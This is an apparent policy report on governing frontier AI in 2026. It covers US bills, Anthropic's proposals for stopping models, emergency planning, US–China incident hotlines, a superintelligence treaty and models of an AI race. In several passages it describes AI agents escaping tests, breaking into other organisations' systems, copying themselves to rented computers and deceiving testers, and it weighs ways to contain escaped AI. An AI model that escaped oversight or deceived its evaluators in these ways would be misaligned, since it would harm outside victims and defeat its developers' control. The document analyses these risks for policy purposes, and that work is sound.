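None of these was law by early December. Lieu's bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to do so, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party takes control in January.

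As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones. The changes may win over Democrats but lose the bill some of its Republican and industry support.

Senate negotiators had been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

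### What the companies propose

Anthropic has made three proposals in six months, and they differ most on who could stop a model. In June it proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. The Decoder reports that Amodei compared this to the technical inspections aircraft must pass.

In October the company circulated a draft bill with a much weaker power. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could halt a model. The draft would also have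 overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

A judge can protect a company from an official with a grudge, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. But hearings take time, and a stopping power is meant for emergencies. The Kill Switch Act handles emergencies better because it requires the company to comply first and appeal afterwards.

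On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, returned to a stronger position. He proposed five elements for a federal law:

- Risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release.
- Compulsory testing by agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
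- A waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successors.
- Capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching safeguards.

Rules on training and internal use would apply at the stage where most of the 2026 incidents began. Amodei also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, and wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

The waiting period, the newest idea, would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would give people time to study the new model before it contributed to a more capable one. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

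Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Slowing down is a real disadvantage in a market where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though Anthropic can reverse all of these measures whenever it likes.

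The wait would slow recursive self-improvement without preventing it. Companies could keep using their older models for research during the wait, and METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each counted as new, Google might always be waiting, but if none did, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

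Some of the pressure for legislation comes from the companies' own staff. Solender reports that several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees spoke publicly in September about existential risks from the companies' products, which revived interest in older bills. Employees can also report problems that a regulator would miss, if the law protects them for doing so. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but a federal whistleblower bill has been pending in a House committee since May 2025.

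### Too much law or too little

In September, Trump dismissed the calls for regulation by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He seemed to mean that the danger could not be real. Others on the right think the rules would benefit the companies asking for them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the auditors would come from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed only at frontier developers, which can afford many lawyers, would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei has no plan to restrain the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

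The complaint about newcomers has limited force against these bills because their thresholds exclude almost every start-up. A start-up that grew into a frontier developer, however, would have to follow rules that its rivals had helped to write. The complaints about auditors and officials are more serious. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the pay did not depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should choose the auditor or pay it from a levy. The administration's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials can abuse such powers, which is an argument for written criteria and quick appeals.

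The technology industry's main demand is a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The figure covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show how much it would cost to make a handful of developers report dangerous incidents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks but objects to blocking state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

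Critics who want more regulation doubt both Amodei's measures and his company's sincerity. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is its own October draft, which lacked most of them. He had called that draft "pretty reasonable" at the time, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He suggests a fair test, which is to write the bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

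The most serious objection comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that judging models one by one cannot work because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Approval might then only help companies claim that their models are safe. AISI's experience supports their premise, since its tests in the spring did not predict what agents did in July. But their conclusion is too strong, because a regulator that cannot certify a model as safe can still act on clear evidence that it is unsafe, such as repeated attacks on outsiders. The objection applies better to any law that treats a passed test as a reason to stop monitoring a model.

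Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would bind only companies subject to American law. Getting other countries to join would take diplomacy, and a domestic law could at most make its restrictions depend on whether they do.

### Preparing for an emergency

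A legal power to stop an AI system is of little use if officials do not know that they need it. RAND, an American research organisation, found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that governments and developers lacked agreed warning signs, clear routes for raising the alarm and well-tested ways to contain a system. Mengesha and colleagues' 2026 planning paper found similar gaps in Britain, and the summer's incidents revealed several of them in practice.

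Detection currently depends on the developer, and every reporting deadline starts only when a company notices something. Officials would also need sources such as victims, cloud providers that see unusual use of their computers, and staff who can go to a regulator directly.

They would then have to decide what they were dealing with. In a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", players acting as senior American officials had to respond to cyberattacks before they knew who or what was behind them. The right response to an attack by China could be useless against an AI agent that nobody controls, and retaliating against the wrong party could start a war. The outages of November 2026, which a cabinet secretary suspected AI of causing, show how easily officials could make the opposite mistake and wrongly blame AI.

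Governments also need the authority to act. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or security, including before the damage happens. In principle, they could order a data centre in Britain to shut down. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ministers would have to work out during a crisis how it applied to AI.

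The closest thing to a government shutdown of frontier AI so far was an unintended effect of export law. The Commerce Department's June order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Officials can therefore get a commercial model withdrawn, but they had no plan for moving its users to a substitute. The lack of a plan would matter far more if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, which is why the Kill Switch Act mentions backup systems and earlier versions.

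A company's off switch would also fail against a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers. Governments would have to find those machines and get their owners, possibly in several countries, to turn them off. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND considered how to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other AI to hunt the first. None was reliable, and the first two would do enormous harm. The useful preparations are therefore those that let people act in the first hours or days.

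There is little public sign that any government has rehearsed a response to loss of control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024 with companies and other agencies, but they were mainly about attacks on AI systems and ordinary cybersecurity. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to federal playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. In China, a former minister has called for regular emergency drills.

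An exercise needs no new law and costs very little. The Super Intelligence Force could invite the companies that signed the Accord to rehearse a repeat of July, except that this time the agents copy a model to rented computers abroad before anyone notices. Officials would quickly learn whom they need to call, what they can legally order and how long a shutdown takes.

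## What governments have agreed with each other about AI danger

Officials rehearsing an AI emergency would soon face a scenario in which the developer, the victim or the computers were in another country. National law is of little help in such cases, as Australia found with OpenAI. Agreements between governments could fill part of this gap.

Governments can most easily agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. They can also share tests, so that one country's AI security institute doesn't have to rediscover what another already knows. Limits on development would do more, because a country that slowed down would have less reason to fear that rivals would overtake it. But each side would suspect the other of cheating unless it could verify the limits, for example by inspecting data centres.

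So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for incidents and have talked about comparing their testing methods. They have not agreed on any limits, so there is nothing to verify.

### Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Biden and Xi met that November, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

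The subject returned under Trump in the summer of 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that news of a planned AI dialogue came out on 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The two governments must already have been discussing the dialogue, so the disclosure probably did not prompt it.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had focused on the channel in meetings before the summit. But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, which he thought was at least a year behind (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree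 to set up AI safety channel*).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump told him that the two countries should expand their cooperation on AI. Trump himself said that having at least minimal safeguards was a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

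| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Main dangers named in September | Uncontrollable agents; terrorists or criminals with cyber or biological weapons | "Misuse and abuse" |
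| AI safety, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More coordination, and AI always under human control |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | A person always involved, according to Bessent | Nothing in writing |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. Officials emphasised different things when explaining them. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither word covers an agent that acts against its own developer's wishes. Bessent did mention such agents, but only as a possible topic for future talks (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

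### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which he called very important (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, an American government broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

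The lack of a written text matters because Bessent gave two versions of the promise in the same interview. In one, people must be involved in any military decision, so a drone could not choose its own target. In the other, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would still allow a drone to choose its target. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe the promise the same way. The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought.

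Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a strike is "involved" in the decision but has little control over it. The understanding also concerns AI that armed forces choose to use, so it would not cover an agent that broke into another country's computers by itself while a company was testing it.

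### Whether the channel exists

In mid-November the leaders were still expected to bring the hotline "closer to fruition", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. No public report by early December showed that the hotline was open or which officials would use it. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was a separate meeting or whether the governments counted the leaders' talks in Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

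A similar promise made in 2015 did not last. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and they planned a hotline in case an incident escalated. The regular talks ended within about two years, and American officials later accused China of breaking the wider agreement, which also banned stealing trade secrets. A hotline would be more useful now, because a government may have to explain an attack that an AI agent launched without orders.

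### If one country's agents entered the other's infrastructure

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes the test and gets into the control network of a Chinese electricity company. If Chinese engineers noticed an intruder working from American addresses, they would reasonably suspect American spies, who do try to get into Chinese networks. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

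With a working channel, a Chinese official would describe the intrusion and ask whether it was American. The American official would have to ask the intelligence agencies, which might not want to answer, and then the AI companies, which might not know. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. The honest first answer would probably be that nobody knew yet. A useful agreement would therefore set a deadline for a fuller answer and commit both sides not to retaliate in the meantime, at least while the power stayed on.

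If a company then recognised the agent as its own, it could stop the run and hand over a record of which addresses the agent had used, when it had acted, and which files and passwords it had taken. Chinese engineers could compare this with their own records and remove anything the agent had left behind. But the company's record could reveal software flaws that American agencies would like to keep for themselves, and the Chinese request would show what China's defenders could detect.

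The exchange works much better if the warning comes before the victim notices anything. A spy has no reason to announce a successful break-in, so an early warning is good evidence that the attack was not deliberate. But a government can only give such a warning if its companies tell it what their AI agents have done. No American federal law requires this, and China's main AI rules don't cover internal tests. A domestic legal duty to report incidents would therefore make the hotline much more useful.

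### What the two sides must settle first

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. If the definition is too broad, urgent messages will get lost among minor ones, but if it covers only proven AI attacks, officials will wait for proof while the damage spreads.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and so to war. Because the agreement included unexplained incidents, neither side had to establish the cause before notifying the other. An AI version could cover any suspected intrusion by an agent into the other country's power, water, hospital, financial or military systems.

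The United States and China must also decide who answers calls on the line. That official needs enough authority to question spies and company executives in the middle of the night, and permission from the country's leaders to reply. China has sometimes left existing lines unanswered. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would need to know which line to use.

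Proving that an agent acted on its own is the hardest of these problems. Once governments accept "a rogue agent did it" as an explanation, one could use it to excuse an attack it ordered. A company's records would help, but a state or a misaligned agent could have falsified them. An outside team could examine the developer's systems, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July attack, though China would have little reason to trust an all-American team. The two governments could agree in advance on a few investigators. They could also agree that the country whose agent caused the damage would pay for repairs, which would make the excuse less attractive.

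### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed in a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which created no binding duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set themselves beforehand. That promise, made by companies rather than governments, is the closest the summits have come to a limit on development.

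The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in France, and JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In February 2026 India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which focused on widening access to AI and using it for development.

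The change of subject made sense for most attending countries, because they have no frontier developer to restrain and much to gain from cheaper AI. It also left governments without a regular high-level meeting devoted to loss of control. All four summits took place before the first known break-ins of 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

The testing institutes have kept working on safety. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have run joint exercises, including one on AI agents, in which they apply the same tests to the same models and compare results. This is useful because small differences in test setup can change the results. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It can't make a developer hand over a model, and China is not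 a member.

Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Tests of hacking ability would be a bad place to start, because users learn something about hacking from a good one. Tests of whether a model obeys an order to shut down would reveal much less, and American and Chinese institutes could run them on each other's openly published models without asking for secret access.

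In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and dangers, and an annual dialogue on AI between governments. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel can give governments a shared description of a danger, such as its definition of loss of control, but it can't inspect a company or order anyone to act.

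### Trump's refusal and Xi's offer

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to VOA. Afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). The two remarks are compatible if Trump will accept understandings between the two leading powers but will not accept an international body with authority over American companies. A channel for incidents fits that position, because warning China about an agent would not slow an American company down.

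China says it wants global rules for AI. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In October 2026, Wang called for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the UN to have a central role.

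China gives up little by taking this position at the moment. Its companies trail the American ones, so a limit at today's frontier would restrict them less, and it would gain influence by leading a new organisation. An offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres would be better evidence of its sincerity, but there is no public sign of one. Trump's suspicion that China wants to hold America back is therefore reasonable, although global rules would not necessarily be a mistake. Chinese state media have likewise dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as scaremongering meant to protect America's lead.

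### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe in detail what a strict treaty would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to escape human control. They would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI. The main rules are:

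- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- **Research.** Governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
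- **Enforcement.** Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The United States and China would lead the council in charge and could each verify compliance independently. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them.

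The upper training limit is very low. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high, and DeepSeek had already used about four times the limit to train R1. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods get more out of the same computing power each year.

The limits on training and chips reinforce each other. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would reach the lower training threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. To reach it sooner, a cheat would have to link many small clusters or build a large one, and either would be easier to find than a few machines.

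The ban on research looks much weaker. A data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention, but a few people can improve a training method on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which could expose a large laboratory but might miss a small team. If such a team succeeded, a model trained within the limits could still become dangerous.

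A halt agreed now would also leave today's agents running, including the kinds that broke into other people's systems in 2026, so governments would still need national rules for them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP in November that "some kind of arms control treaty" for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, although he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. That confidence also makes a halt less appealing, because the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, but they say China would have to stop as well, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if only the United States stopped.

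An AI treaty would be hard to verify even if leaders wanted one. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, largely by satellite, and did not agree to regular inspections at each other's missile sites until 1987. Satellites can count missile silos and find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI treaty would therefore need intrusive inspections from the start, and the governments involved have not yet named the people who would take each other's calls.

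A crisis could change the politics quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Scher and colleagues want the text of an agreement ready for a crisis. Even for governments that reject a halt, it makes sense to adopt one part of their plan and start recording where their advanced chips are. This would not commit any country to slowing down, and it will become harder as the chips spread.

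## Whether racing for AI and guarding against it fit together

The United States wants to lead the world in AI, and since September 2026 it has also wanted its companies to keep their AI agents under control. Whether one policy can do both depends partly on what countries are racing for. They can compete to have the strongest AI industry, as they do in cars or aircraft, and still have safety rules. It is harder to combine safety rules with a race to superintelligence between governments that expect the winner to dominate everyone else.

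### The case for getting there first

Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Jay Clayton, via the Wall Street Journal, as saying "The risk of not being first is high". He was talking mainly about foreign adversaries, but supporters of a race can extend his remark to misalignment.

If somebody will build very capable AI whatever any single country does, the leading country can stop for three months to study a model that deceives its testers and still be ahead when it resumes. A country in second place would fall further behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who forecast a government AGI project, made this point in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." He wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on alignment while AI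 systems were improving themselves, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

A leading country can also bargain for safety rules by making access to its chips and models conditional on them. It meets new failures first and gets the first chance to fix them. A cautious country that drops out of the race is still exposed to whatever a careless rival builds. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) tried to combine concerns about competition and safety. He warned that superintelligence built by any nation in today's conditions could bring an existential crisis, and recommended a strategy to "protect, promote, and prepare".

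Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner took too much for granted. They argue that China might attack before the United States finished, an American monopoly on superintelligence might produce a dictator at home, and Washington might not care enough about safety to use its lead for it. The last objection is the most damaging, because the Manhattan Project showed that a country whose lead gives it room to be cautious may still not be.

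Supporters can reply that a government could bind itself in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a state-run project would need: risk thresholds at which work must stop, checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue, a board with legal authority to say no, and a real option to abandon the goal. The US government has adopted nothing comparable, either in its June 2026 order or in the White House Accord.

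American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that paused alone would lose its position to another American company well before China caught up. The United States can use its lead over China to slow down only if all its developers slow down together, which in practice requires a law or a firm agreement between them. People who justify the race by saying it will make AI safer therefore need the kind of regulation that many of them oppose.

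### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to finish first. Their model has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability counts compared with taking risks |
| s | A team's safety precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
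| e | Enmity between teams, from 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The leader's capability minus the runner-up's |

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability c minus its level of precautions s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

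In one example, two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, enmity is 0.8, and both teams know these numbers. If the leader chooses safety of 0.25, it scores 0.45. To beat that, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.05, which would give it less than a 5% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 25% chance of an outcome it values at 0.2, which is worth 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The runner-up would overtake if the leader chose any higher level of safety, so the leader stays at 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

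In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead in this example would raise safety to 0.5, as Aschenbrenner would expect, but so would halving the enmity. A government that widened its lead by 10% but raised enmity by 20%, perhaps by announcing that it meant to dominate its rival, would be less safe.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster in a race between two teams, before either team's capability is set, calculated with the paper's formulas. The percentages apply only to the model and are not forecasts.

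| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.8, μ = 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Enmity 0.4, μ = 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Enmity 0.8, μ = 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut corners on safety too. Openness therefore does not always help. But these teams learn nothing about each other's precautions. Proof that a rival was also being careful, which a treaty would try to supply, would be a different kind of information. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 59% in the first row becomes 79%.

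Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that they left a lot out of their model, such as different levels of enmity between different teams. Readers in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, also objected that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all, and that the model has no government regulator.

Customers punish some kinds of carelessness, such as an agent deleting their files. They have less reason to notice harm to outsiders, which may be why GPT‑6 Astra did better in OpenAI's office tests than in AISI's hacking tests.

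Suppose that, in the two-team example, the leader's government requires safety of at least 0.5 and the runner-up's government requires nothing. The leader's score falls to 0.2, and the runner-up wins with safety of just under 0.3. The risk of disaster falls only from 75% to just over 70%. So Clayton and his colleagues have a point about rules that significantly slow development and bind only one side. Their point doesn't apply to duties that barely slow development, such as reporting incidents, or to rules that bind both sides.

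### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions held by supporters of a race to superintelligence make racing a terrible idea. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even nuclear deterrence, and that governments are rational, understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

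If the United States were close to such an advantage, China would have a strong reason to stop it while it still could. China would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the American project, or expected to win. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second is implausible because the project would need enormous data centres. In the third, the race would be close, so the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work may also provoke an attack.

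Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so one country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast. That is also when misaligned AI would be hardest to control, because methods that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next and nobody would have time to replace them. Even if the country's AI project kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over China.

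Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with the numbers below, in which the American payoff comes first. (The paper prints the two unequal pairs the other way round, but its text only makes sense with this reading.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
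| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give the United States enough confidence to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

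The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at only 2. At 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would not race in order to hold back itself. Above 10, it would want to race even if it was certain that China would not. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the main objection to relying on restraint. Armed forces want abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and nobody can reliably check compliance, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI and that the economy would not yet depend on it. The first claim is doubtful, because companies train their most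 capable models for ordinary customers, and an inspector at a large data centre would struggle to tell which training run was forbidden. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is also limited to governments that want superintelligence for military advantage. A government that only wants its companies to sell more AI than Chinese companies doesn't hold the beliefs they use to argue against the race, and they accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

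### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing to build superintelligence, which they think treaties cannot do. If one country tried, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project first. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already exists between the United States and China.

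A rival could start with spying, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally the building itself. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to each other, put data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Countries would go on competing in chips, weapons and business. Racing and guarding against loss of control would then fit together, because the threat of sabotage would rule out the most dangerous part of the race.

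Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war because another was doing something that looked harmless. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if countries protected their projects against hackers, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the stand-off unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is unrealistic, because underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to insiders.

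Escaped agents add another problem, because a government that already expected sabotage would be quicker to mistake an accidental break-in for an attack and retaliate. Deterrence also would not have prevented any of the break-ins of 2026, since the agents came from ordinary commercial developers and no government had tried to rush ahead in AI.

### Four assumptions that decide the matter

Whether racing makes sense depends largely on how likely misalignment is compared with the danger from a rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad. If the government thought only of its own survival, it would build superintelligence, but if the chance of losing control were 30%, it would hold back. Nobody knows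 either probability, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same reports.

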